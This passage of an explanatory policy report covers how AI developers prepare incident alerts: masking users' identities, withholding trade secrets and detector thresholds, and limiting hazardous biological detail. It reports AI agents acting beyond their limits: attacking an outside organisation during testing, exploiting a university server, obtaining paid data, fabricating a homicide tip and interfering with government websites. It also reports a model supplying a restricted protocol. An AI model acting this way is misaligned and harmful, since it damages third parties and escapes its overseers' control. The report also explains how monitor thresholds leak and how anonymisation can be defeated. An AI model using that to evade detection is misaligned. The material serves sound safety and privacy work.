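To mask a transcript, a detector first marks each passage that looks like an identifier and assigns it a type. A program then replaces the passage with a label such as [NAME] or [PHONE], and ideally a person checks the result. Older detectors rely heavily on fixed patterns and word lists, while newer ones are trained models that also use the surrounding words. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for eight types of identifier, including names, addresses, account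 numbers and passwords. It can run on a laptop, so a developer can use it without sending the transcript to anyone else.

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real identifiers that it finds, or TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of identifiers it catches and FN the number it misses. Precision is the share of marked passages that are real identifiers, or TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of harmless passages it marks. If a detector marks 25 passages in the example transcript and 19 of them are among the 20 real identifiers, its recall is 19/20, or 95%, and its precision is 19/25, or 76%. The missed identifier may expose somebody, and removing the six harmless passages deletes text that the recipient might have needed.

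A recall of 95% applies to each identifier separately. If the detector catches each of the 20 identifiers in a transcript independently with probability 0.95, the chance that none leaks is 0.95^20, or about 36%. On average, one identifier gets through per transcript. The chance of a clean transcript rises to 67% with a recall of 98% and falls to 4% with a recall of 85%. The developer would need a recall of about 99.7% for a 95% chance of a clean transcript.

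Independence is only an assumption, and real errors tend to cluster. A detector that misses an unusual surname in turn 3 will probably miss it again in turn 30. In the extreme case, where a detector catches either all 20 identifiers in a transcript or none, 95% recall gives a 95% chance of a clean transcript. But if the detector misses exactly one identifier in every transcript, recall is still 95% and no transcript is clean. At 95% recall, the chance of a clean transcript could therefore be anywhere from zero to 95%.

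Recall also varies by type of identifier. De Bourcy and colleagues found that when a phrase announcing the type came just before the item, Privacy Filter caught 99.4% of names but only 41.4% of addresses. At those rates, a transcript with 19 names and one address would have an average recall of 96.5%. Applying the simple formula to that average gives a 49% chance of no leak, but multiplying the recall rates for all 20 items gives 37%.

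### How detectors perform in tests

Privacy Filter reached 98% recall on a standard benchmark, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). In a harder test, where identifiers appeared with no clue to what they were, recall fell to 58%. The filter also had trouble when a user defined a code word for an account number early in a chat and gave the number much later. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the same model on 32 benchmarks and found recall of 70% to 85% on most sets of personal data and 49% on English financial text. These figures are lower than 98% partly because Uppala counted only exact matches, so a half-masked name was a miss.

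The two evaluations' results differ more for other scripts. Uppala's scores for names in Ukrainian and Farsi were close to zero, while de Bourcy and colleagues at OpenAI measured a recall of 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic. Uppala used encyclopedic text, much of it presumably about public figures, whose names the filter is designed to leave in place. The OpenAI team used invented messages containing private data, which are closer to a chat transcript.

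Older tools do much worse than large language models at finding the most sensitive items. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Microsoft's widely used detector Presidio found 7% of them, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio can also remove too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that it had a recall of up to 78% on tutoring transcripts but a precision of only about 24%, because it mistook mathematical notation for personal data. It could make the same mistake in a conversation full of laboratory quantities.

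Even the benchmarks are uncertain. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) relabelled one of them under a stricter definition of PII. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the labelled items failed to qualify, often because nothing in the sentence showed what the number was. Judgements from two language models matched the new labels in about 70% of a sample of disputed cases. A developer that wants a reliable recall figure should measure recall on its own flagged conversations.

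### Consistent pseudonyms

If both colleagues in the example transcript become [NAME], the reader can't tell which of them ordered materials and which objected. To preserve that information, the developer can use consistent pseudonyms. It keeps a table that links each real name to a label, such as "Colleague A", and uses the label wherever the person appears. The software has to recognise when a surname, a nickname and initials refer to the same person, or it will split one colleague into two. The developer stores the table separately and can later reveal a single name to the police if they show a need for it. It should make a new table for each alert so that recipients can't use the labels to link one alert to another.

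Some tools replace identifying details with realistic substitutes instead of labels. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) tested this with language models running on local machines. Recall was 99%, and questions about the altered text still got the right answer up to 96% of the time. The method needed more computing because the models had 7 to 20 billion parameters. Realistic substitutes help hide any real name the tool misses, because a reader can't tell it from the invented ones around it. In an alert, however, an invented name could lead an investigator to a real person who shares it, so plain labels are safer.

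### Re-identification by language models

Pseudonyms leave combinations of other details intact, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether these could identify people. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave interviews with scientists to ordinary AI agents that could search the web. The agents linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific published works, which in some cases identified the scientist. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the interviews and judged that they had correctly identified 9 scientists, while two further answers looked wrong.

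To get results they could check, Lermen and colleagues also chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, summarised each user's posts, and asked an agent to find the person. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%, and gave no answer for most of the rest. The search cost $1 to $4 per person. These users had not hidden their identities, so they were easier to find than most.

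Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran the largest test on interview transcripts. They took public information about 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, and had a model write a realistic interview for each. After removing names and other direct identifiers, they told 15 configurations of AI models to identify the speakers, with up to ten web searches per interview in most cases. The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the speakers, averaging between 41 seconds and about four minutes per speaker. Three models with freely downloadable weights could identify 15% to 28% without searching, because they had learned about the people in training.

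People with little public presence are much harder to identify. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a small model and couldn't confirm every match, so the true rate may be higher. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide to the average user than the 47% for people who had publicised themselves. But someone who asks for help with restricted biological work may well be a published researcher, like the scientists in Li's test.

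### Rewriting the text

A language model can rewrite a transcript to obscure the details that masking leaves behind. The simplest method is to paraphrase each message. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) surveys more elaborate methods. In adversarial rewriting, one model tries to guess facts about the speaker, another changes the passages that revealed them, and the process repeats. Other methods insert false details to mislead an attacker, or replace true details with more general ones, so that "a hospital in Leeds" becomes "a hospital in northern England". Only generalizing details suits evidence, since false details would make the alert inaccurate.

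Wen and Li compared several treatments on 143 of their interviews in which at least one model had already identified the speaker. The table gives the share of speakers that 12 configurations could still identify.

| Treatment | Text changed | Average across configurations | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of direct identifiers | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking of named entities with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
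| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrasing of telltale passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Masking of telltale passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

To find the identifying passages, Wen and Li recorded what the attacking models had searched for, traced the searches back to the text, and trained a small model to spot similar passages. Masking these passages worked far better than masking names and places. Using false details instead worked about as well on average, but several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. However, the comparison measures how much text changed, not how useful the rest was, and even a 2.64% change could remove the one sentence that explains why a request was dangerous.

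A developer could use the same idea before it sends a file, by asking a model with web search to identify the user. If the model succeeds, its searches show which passages need more work. A failure is less informative, because a later model may succeed. On the 143 interviews before treatment, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the speakers with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified up to 95%. A recipient may keep an evidence file for years, so text that is anonymous when the developer sends it may become identifiable later.

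### Why some transcripts resist masking

Long conversations give a detector more chances to miss an identifier. At a recall of 95%, the chance of catching every identifier is 60% if a transcript contains 10 and 13% if it contains 40. Long conversations also contain more details that can be combined to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common. Cutting the opening turns, where people often introduce themselves, can leave most of the personal details in place. In Wen and Li's interviews, more than half of these details came after the first of eight rounds.

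Masking doesn't hide a user's writing style, which remains in the words the detector leaves unchanged. Spelling mistakes, favourite phrases and never using capital letters can link a transcript to posts under the user's real name. Paraphrasing removes much of this evidence, but it also removes the user's exact words, which investigators may need to judge intent. The developer can limit the risk of identification by quoting the model's replies and paraphrasing only the user's messages, as long as the replies don't repeat what the user wrote.

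Rare events are hard to hide because one search may be enough to find them. A mention of a freezer failure contains no name for a detector to mask, but if the failure made the local news, the report may name the laboratory. The difficult part of the attack is finding the right page. In Wen and Li's test, the models identified the person 91% of the time once the person's name had appeared in the search results. Identification is also easier when there are fewer plausible candidates, and an outsider who already suspects someone at a particular institute has far fewer people to consider than an agent searching the whole web.

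### Summaries and group statistics

The developer can avoid sending the user's words at all. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading their chats. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private information (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

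In a test on 5,000 conversations, the share containing private information fell from about 10% in the raw text to 1.5% in the individual summaries and zero in the group descriptions. An automated grader produced these figures, and it counted text as non-private if the text could describe at least a few thousand people. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Summaries also lose information. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, usually the less harmful ones. In an alert, the omitted requests could be the ones that make an innocent explanation plausible. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that group descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions encourage the model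 to name harmful behaviour clearly. A recipient who has only the summary can't check it against the conversation.

The minimum group size limits what group statistics reveal about any one person. If a group must contain at least 50 people, someone who knows that a particular person is in it has at most a 1 in 50 chance of picking that person's conversation at random. But if everyone in the group shares the sensitive fact, membership alone reveals it. Subtraction can also expose a small group. In Anthropic's example, the system reports that 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, and it suppresses the high category. A reader can still work out that the one remaining conversation shows high frustration.

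An attacker may also be able to fill a group with planted conversations. If 49 of the 50 are planted, the last one must be the target's, so the attacker's chance of picking it out rises from 2% to 100%. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) exploited this weakness in a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats as targets. When they knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness in up to 39% of cases with Claude models, compared with 22% by guessing from those facts alone. With 100,000 chats in the system, a more cautious version of the attack worked on only 2% of targets, even when the attacker knew five symptoms, but every answer it gave was correct.

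Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, because outsiders learn the sampling period only after a study has ended. In the pilot programme described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups each received only categories and percentages from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic commissioned an audit of data from the pilot, and privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks on it and identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know enough about a study to plant them. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes, mainly because the auditors had linked one group to a particular software project.

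An alert about a single user depends more on the individual summary, because one conversation can't meet a minimum group size. The evidence on individual summaries is less reassuring than Clio's 1.5%. Annamalai and colleagues found that summaries by Claude Haiku 3 still mentioned the illness in 49% of their medical chats and the person's gender in 53%, despite instructions to omit personal information. Their chats were full of such details, and Clio's grader might pass a summary that mentions an illness but doesn't name the person. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a summary is anonymous just because it asked the model to anonymize it. Group statistics are better suited to alerts about patterns, such as several hundred accounts trying the same jailbreak.

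### The example alert

For each method, the table shows what the recipient would see of the 40-turn transcript and what an outsider who obtained the file could still work out. The protocol is hazardous regardless of who asked for it, so it needs separate treatment in every version.

| Method | What the recipient sees | What an outsider could still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | All 40 turns, with labels such as [NAME] | Possibly a missed identifier, since the chance of a clean file is about 36% at 95% recall with independent errors. The virus research, the move and the freezer failure could lead to the user's name. |
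| Consistent pseudonyms | The same turns, with "User", "Employer" and "Colleagues A and B" | The same, plus what each colleague did, which could help to identify them once the user is known |
| Rewriting in general terms | A biologist who recently changed jobs and lost some samples | The user's field and rough circumstances. A web search would probably fail, but a former colleague might recognise the story. |
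| Individual summary | A user with laboratory experience sought restricted help, and the model supplied a protocol | The user's training, and any detail that the model failed to leave out |
| Group statistics | Nothing, unless enough other users made similar requests | Almost nothing about this user |

To prepare the transcript for the AI Office, the developer could combine several of these methods. It would drop the turns unrelated to the biological work, use pseudonyms in the rest, and put the three identifying details in general terms. A reviewer would then read the whole file, which is feasible for 40 turns but not for millions of chats. The developer would keep the original and the table of pseudonyms in case the police later need to find the user.

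## Trade secrets and other confidential business information

After the developer removes the user's identity from the example alert, it still contains the classifier's score, the threshold and the reading from inside the model. These show how the developer's monitoring works, though they reveal nothing about the user. Other alerts may reveal how a company trains its models, or a weakness in the systems of an organisation that an AI agent has broken into. Companies tend to label all such material "confidential" or "proprietary", whether the risk is that a rival might copy it or that somebody might use it to get past a safeguard. The sender of an alert has to treat these two risks differently.

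### What an alert can reveal about a developer

The ratings in this table are rough, because much depends on how detailed the material is.

| Material | Use to a rival | Use to someone avoiding detection | What the alert can contain instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the design of the neural network) and training methods | High | Usually low | The model's name and version |
| Unreleased capabilities | High | Low | The one ability that matters to the incident |
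| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Some | Some, if it contains safety rules | A paraphrase of the instruction that failed |
| Raw model reasoning | High, because a rival can train its own model on it | Some | Short extracts, or counts |
| Readings from inside the model | High for the method, low for a single number | High for the method | What the detector recognises and whether it raised a flag |
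| Detector thresholds | Low | High | Whether the conversation was above the threshold |

Knowing that a monitor raises a flag at 0.80 would greatly help a user who wants to avoid detection, but it is almost useless to a rival because the number applies only to that classifier. The developer therefore has a security reason to keep the threshold secret, even if disclosing it would never reduce sales.

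The type of risk also affects who should receive the material. A developer would not send its training methods to a competitor, but it may want to warn competitors about a weakness in a detector, because their detectors may have the same weakness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses of this kind.

A training method can stay valuable for years, but disclosing a gap in a detector is much less dangerous once the developer has closed it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors assess its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published this about four months after closing the gap, partly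 so that other developers would look for the same fault. Publishing it while the gap was open would have told people how to get unfiltered answers.

Developers can often report what matters without giving away their methods. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged an unreleased model that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, a disclosure that doesn't reveal how to build such a model. Developers can also report counts from a model's reasoning instead of the raw text. After one of its models attacked an outside organisation during a test, Anthropic found that 87% of the model's reasoning treated the targets as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else, according to SecurityWeek. Those figures help show whether the model meant to attack an outside organisation, but nobody can check how Anthropic sorted the passages without reading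 some of them.

### How trade secret protection works

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any technical or business information can be a trade secret if it passes two tests. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Until 2016, the second test referred to what "the public" knew. The change matters in a small industry because a training technique that every leading laboratory uses isn't secret from the people who could profit from it, even if nobody else has heard of it.

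Trade secret law treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as proper means of learning a secret, so a developer would struggle to claim as secret any behaviour that outsiders can observe by using a released model. No office examines trade secrets in advance, as patent offices do with inventions, so a company's claim stays untested until someone disputes it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived guide for prosecutors, gives examples of reasonable measures to protect a trade secret. A company can tell staff that the information is secret, limit access to people who need it, require confidentiality agreements and lock documents away. The measures don't have to be perfect, but they should match the value of the secret. Information that any junior employee of a very large company could open might not qualify as a trade secret. According to the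 guide, what a company regards as its "crown jewels" is often well known in the industry. However, a new combination of publicly known parts can qualify, so a monitor that uses only published techniques may still be a trade secret as a whole.

An owner can share a trade secret for a limited purpose without losing legal protection, as companies do with suppliers who sign confidentiality agreements. The owner loses that protection by telling people who have no duty to keep the secret. At least one court has held that an anonymous internet post can end the protection, even if it stays up only briefly.

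Before sending an alert, the developer should mark the secret passages, address them to particular officials and confirm what duty of confidence those officials have. US federal employees already have one, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. A private company whose server an agent has entered may have no such duty until it agrees to one. A general inbox, which OpenAI used to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, is a poor place to send secrets.

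### When an agency later reveals a secret

A legislature can later order the disclosure of information that officials have a duty to keep confidential. The leading case on what the information's owner can then claim is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and it had to submit this data to the government to sell them. A 1978 law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish much of the data and to use it when assessing competitors' products. Monsanto argued that this took its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.

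The Court agreed that a trade secret is property and that the owner loses it once others have the information. But whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on whether the law had guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law provided at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise in the pesticide law, although the Trade Secrets Act punished unauthorised disclosure | No taking |
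| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An explicit promise to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets | A taking, if the promise was broken and compensation fell short |
| After 30 September 1978 | Clear notice that the EPA could publish safety data | No taking |

Even for the data from 1972 to 1978, Monsanto could not block the disclosure. It could only sue for compensation afterwards.

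Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. She thought the Trade Secrets Act, which makes disclosure a crime, gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 promise did. The majority rejected this view, so a developer should not treat the Act as a guarantee and needs an express promise of confidentiality, preferably in the statute under which it reports.

California's law gives developers only part of the protection Monsanto had in the 1970s. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets. Developers know this in advance, so they could hardly demand compensation for such sharing. They would have a better case if the state published a secret, because SB 53 exempts the reports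 from public records requests and keeps trade secrets out of the state's annual summary. A developer could argue that these rules amount to a promise, though a court might find them weaker than the explicit guarantee Monsanto had.

The Court also relied on the fact that Monsanto received permission to sell in return for its data. In a footnote, it added that the company could protect its secrets by selling only abroad. A developer that reports an incident to California receives no licence in return. If a state forced developers to reveal secrets in their reports and then published those secrets, the lack of a licence could help the developers' case against the state. A voluntary alert is simpler, because the developer can leave the secret out.

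### Employees who disclose secrets

A company may sue an employee who sends an alert without its approval. Such suits were an increasingly common tactic before Congress acted in 2016, according to *Passing the Defend Trade Secrets Act is a huge win for whistleblowers* by Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed in court under seal.

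An engineer who confidentially sends a detector's threshold to California's Attorney General, to show that the company has broken SB 53, would probably have immunity. The immunity would not cover posting the threshold online or, on the section's wording, sending it to the EU's AI Office, which is not a federal, state or local body.

Requiring a suspected violation leaves a gap, because a model can behave dangerously without anyone breaking the law. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting staff responsible for managing critical safety risks. If they reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the developer may not stop them from reporting this to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. A trade secret suit might count as punishment, but SB 53 doesn't mention such suits.

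The federal immunity also doesn't excuse unlawful access, so an employee who breaks into a restricted folder to find the threshold is still liable for the break-in. It gives no defence under privacy law to someone who attaches a user's transcript. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer there to a policy on reporting violations. If they do neither, they cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee who never received the notice. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose.

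### The dispute over secrecy labels

Critics say companies use trade secret claims to hide facts about safety. CalMatters points out that Californians can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions for legislators may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. The state's annual summary will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models caused the incidents.

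The history of pesticide regulation supports the critics. In the 1970s, the EPA took "trade secrets" to mean mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued and won a broader definition that included health and safety data. As a result, the agency could not publish much of the evidence behind its decisions until Congress changed the law in 1978.

Developers reply that they will be less candid if they can't control where a report goes. They can point to October 2026, when Anthropic briefed the White House on incidents it had found in its own records and the Super Intelligence Force responded with a public statement describing "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", as Business Standard reports. After a statement like that, a company's lawyers might well advise it to disclose less.

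But fear of public blame doesn't make something a trade secret. In another footnote to *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a company doesn't lose a trade secret when its sales fall because the public learns of a pesticide's harmful side effects. The loss comes from what customers now know, not from a rival's use of the data. By the same reasoning, a developer can't claim as a trade secret the fact that its model hacked someone. If developers need protection from being punished for honest reports, limiting how officials may use the reports would provide it without hiding the facts.

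Separating what a model did from how the developer built it could settle much of the dispute. Congress took this approach with pesticides in a 1978 law that opens the methods and results of safety tests to the public but protects manufacturing and quality control processes. An equivalent rule for AI would open the facts of an incident to the public and protect training methods. Detector settings are harder to classify because they are part of the safety record, but publishing them would weaken the detector.

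### Testing a claim of secrecy

SB 53 allows developers to redact the safety documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Because the law lists cybersecurity separately from trade secrets, a developer can redact a threshold on cybersecurity grounds even if it has no commercial value.

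These rules don't apply to incident reports, the documents that worry the critics cited by CalMatters. SB 53 also doesn't provide for routine checks of the originals, although the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that publishes a document in breach of the rules.

The recipient of an alert can still ask for the same information. A useful justification for withholding something is specific enough to check, such as "the level at which our detector raises a flag, withheld until we replace the detector" rather than just "trade secret". The recipient can then ask who inside the company has access to the information, whether anyone has published it, and what a rival could do with it. The contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, includes an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", so a reader can't even tell what the appendix is about.

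An outside reviewer can check redactions without making the material public. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also draws on evidence from its previous review, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR, and METR depends on what the developer supplies, but it can at least judge whether the missing passages change the argument.

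Before publishing its August 2026 report, Anthropic also gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft omitted or redacted too much. Claude wrote that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and that it could have published a more abstract account. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but the incident stayed out. The review was hardly independent, since a Claude model was reviewing its maker's assessment of Claude models. Still, it took 24 minutes, so a similar check is practical even for an urgent alert, and it can find places where a summary could replace a full redaction.

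### Confidential information of affected organisations

The evidence may also contain other organisations' secrets. Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 described models that had submitted real forms, exploited a flaw on a university's server and obtained paid data for free. Anthropic notified the agencies involved but did not publicly name most of the organisations. Some had asked not to be named, according to Business Standard. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* says the names were withheld to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems.

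An organisation's name is not a trade secret in this situation, but it could lead an attacker to an unfixed flaw. The organisation bears that risk, so the developer should ask it before naming it to anyone who doesn't need the name to respond. Practice varies, and when OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with government websites, the public learned that the affected sites included those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

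Withholding an affected organisation's name makes the developer's account harder to check, because outsiders can't compare it with the organisation's own. This comparison was possible for the false homicide tip because the Philadelphia police, who had received it, published their version. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* quotes both sides. The police confirmed that their system had flagged the tip as spam and that they had found no intrusion, which supports Anthropic's view that the impact was minimal, but they considered the fabricated tip serious in itself.

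An alert that omits an organisation's name may still identify it by describing the website and the flaw, just as a few personal details can identify a user. Other organisations that run similar software need to know the type of flaw, but rarely where the agent found it.

The evidence file may include the organisation's own material. In the university case, the model obtained the code of a script on the server, and in other cases it collected working access tokens, which are digital keys to a service. The developer should remove the tokens from every copy and tell their owners to cancel them. Sharing code can also create legal risk, because misappropriation under federal law can include disclosing a secret without consent after learning that it was acquired by accident or mistake. Code that a server sends to anyone who asks would probably fail the test of reasonable measures, but an agent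 may obtain better-protected material. The safest course is to show such material only to its owner and describe it to everyone else.

### The score, the threshold and the internal reading

In the example alert, the developer should withhold the threshold of 0.80 on security grounds. Exact scores, such as the 0.93 in this alert, would gradually reveal the threshold over a series of alerts, because every flagged conversation scores at or above it. If the scores were spread evenly between 0.80 and 1, the lowest of n scores would average 0.80 + 0.20/(n + 1), which is 0.81 after 19 alerts. Real scores won't be spread so evenly, but the lowest one is always an upper limit on the threshold.

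The developer can avoid this by reporting broad bands, such as "high" and "very high", whose boundaries don't coincide with the threshold. It should also report how often human reviewers confirm the danger in conversations from the same band. That rate would be more useful to the recipient than the exact score, because a score of 0.93 doesn't by itself mean a 93% chance that the conversation is dangerous.

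An outsider can learn little from the internal reading without knowing the method behind it. But details of that method, including which internal activity the detector reads and how the developer trained it, could help a rival or someone trying to avoid detection. The existence of a monitor is often not secret. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes in general terms how the company monitors its own use of AI agents. The alert can therefore disclose what the detector recognises, how often it is wrong and whether it agreed with the classifier. If the developer trained the detector and classifier on the same examples, it should disclose this too, because they may make the same mistakes.

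| Item | In the alert | Withheld | Reason | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Band and confirmation rate | 0.93 | Security | When the developer replaces the classifier |
| Threshold | That the score exceeded it | 0.80 | Security | When the developer changes the threshold or replaces the classifier |
| Internal reading | What the detector recognises, its result and its error rate | The raw reading and the method | Trade secret and security | For the trade secret, when the method becomes known; for security, when the developer retires the detector |

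The police need very little of this confidential information, because a reviewer has read the conversation and can explain why it is alarming. A regulator investigating whether the developer set its monitor's threshold too high would need the exact figure. The developer could show that figure to a named official under a duty of confidence, without putting it in a file that other agencies may copy.

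## Hazardous biological and cyber details

The protocol is the most dangerous item in the example alert, and removing the user's name and the developer's secrets doesn't make it any less dangerous. A model that writes out an attack on a computer system creates a similar problem. In both fields, the sender can usually describe the dangerous text instead of copying it. The rules on who may read the original differ, mainly because a software maker can fix the flaw that an attack exploits, which isn't possible with a biological method.

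### How a warning can spread the hazard

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) divides the risks of spreading true information into several kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general approach that a capable person could develop alone, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to create one. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, because a warning narrows the many options that a person who wants to do harm would otherwise have to search through.

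An alert can create all of these hazards at once. The protocol is a data hazard, and a sentence saying that the model found an unusual route to a known result reveals the idea. Even if the alert leaves out both, readers still learn which area of biology worried the experts. Deleting the protocol therefore solves only part of the problem, and a sender shouldn't include a detail just because it is already on the internet.

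Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a developer normally sends complete transcripts but blacks out a page in one, a thief knows which page to look for. A standard short form for all alerts, whether or not they involve anything hazardous, reveals less.

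### Describing an output without reproducing it

The recipient has to judge how serious the output was, and five facts cover most of what it needs.

| Fact | What to state | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or target | The broad category, such as a virus or web server software | The strain, or the component with the flaw |
| Stage of work | In biology, whether the help concerned planning, obtaining materials or laboratory work; in cyber, whether it concerned finding a flaw, breaking in or moving through a network | The steps |
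| Correctness | Whether a qualified person judged the output correct, and how confidently | The errors and how to correct them |
| Novelty | How far the output goes beyond public sources | The sources, and whatever is new |
| User's ability | Apparent training and access to equipment or accounts | Details that could identify the user |

A model can write a fluent protocol that would never work, so an expert should check it. The alert should include only the expert's verdict on whether the protocol would work, because a list of its mistakes would help someone fix it. The expert's working notes need the same protection as the protocol.

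The developer could rate the information's novelty on a rough scale. The rating would be lowest if anyone could find the information with an ordinary search, in the middle if a specialist would have to combine several papers, and highest if reviewers know of no published equivalent. The highest rating makes the alert more urgent, but a thief who sees it will learn that the withheld text is worth stealing. That rating belongs in the version for officials who decide how quickly to act, not in one that circulates widely.

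The user's ability is the least certain of the five facts. Reviewers can check whether the user's follow-up questions made sense and whether the user mentioned suitable equipment, but users lie, and some paste in questions they don't understand. Describing the user's ability can also reveal who they are, even after other identifying details have been removed. "Has laboratory training" is usually enough for a first warning, and it describes far more people than a job title does.

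### Who may read biological detail

The most detailed industry guidance is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025). It covers planned tests of models rather than alerts, but both require deciding who should see which information. The guidance recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a data or attention hazard.

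The public may learn the main findings, the broad method and the general field, such as virology. A published sample question should omit hazardous specifics, such as the name of the virus. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, vetted researchers and other AI developers, may also see detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold. For the gravest threats, even these readers should see little of these descriptions. Details of a model's specific weaknesses go only to those who need them to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security body.

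The Forum's choice of tier depends partly on the test result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, the researchers may publish only the overall level of risk. A real alert resembles this case more than it does a routine test, because the model has already given the help. The Forum's logic would put the protocol in the most restricted tier and the five-fact description in the middle one. A statement that a model can be exploited may also go to trusted networks if it doesn't identify the model or the method.

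SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that assesses AI models, takes a similar approach. It publishes its results and enough about its methods for readers to interpret them, except for sensitive information. It also states which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. Developers see a report before publication so that they can mark confidential business information. An alert needs both this check and a separate one for hazards, because a lawyer looking for trade secrets may approve a dangerous paragraph.

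The Forum's brief names government agencies as possible readers in both restricted tiers but doesn't explain how to judge whether an individual official should have access. An alert sent to an agency might reach a specialist in biological threats or whoever is monitoring the inbox. The developer should find out who will read it before sending anything beyond the description.

### Classification and export controls

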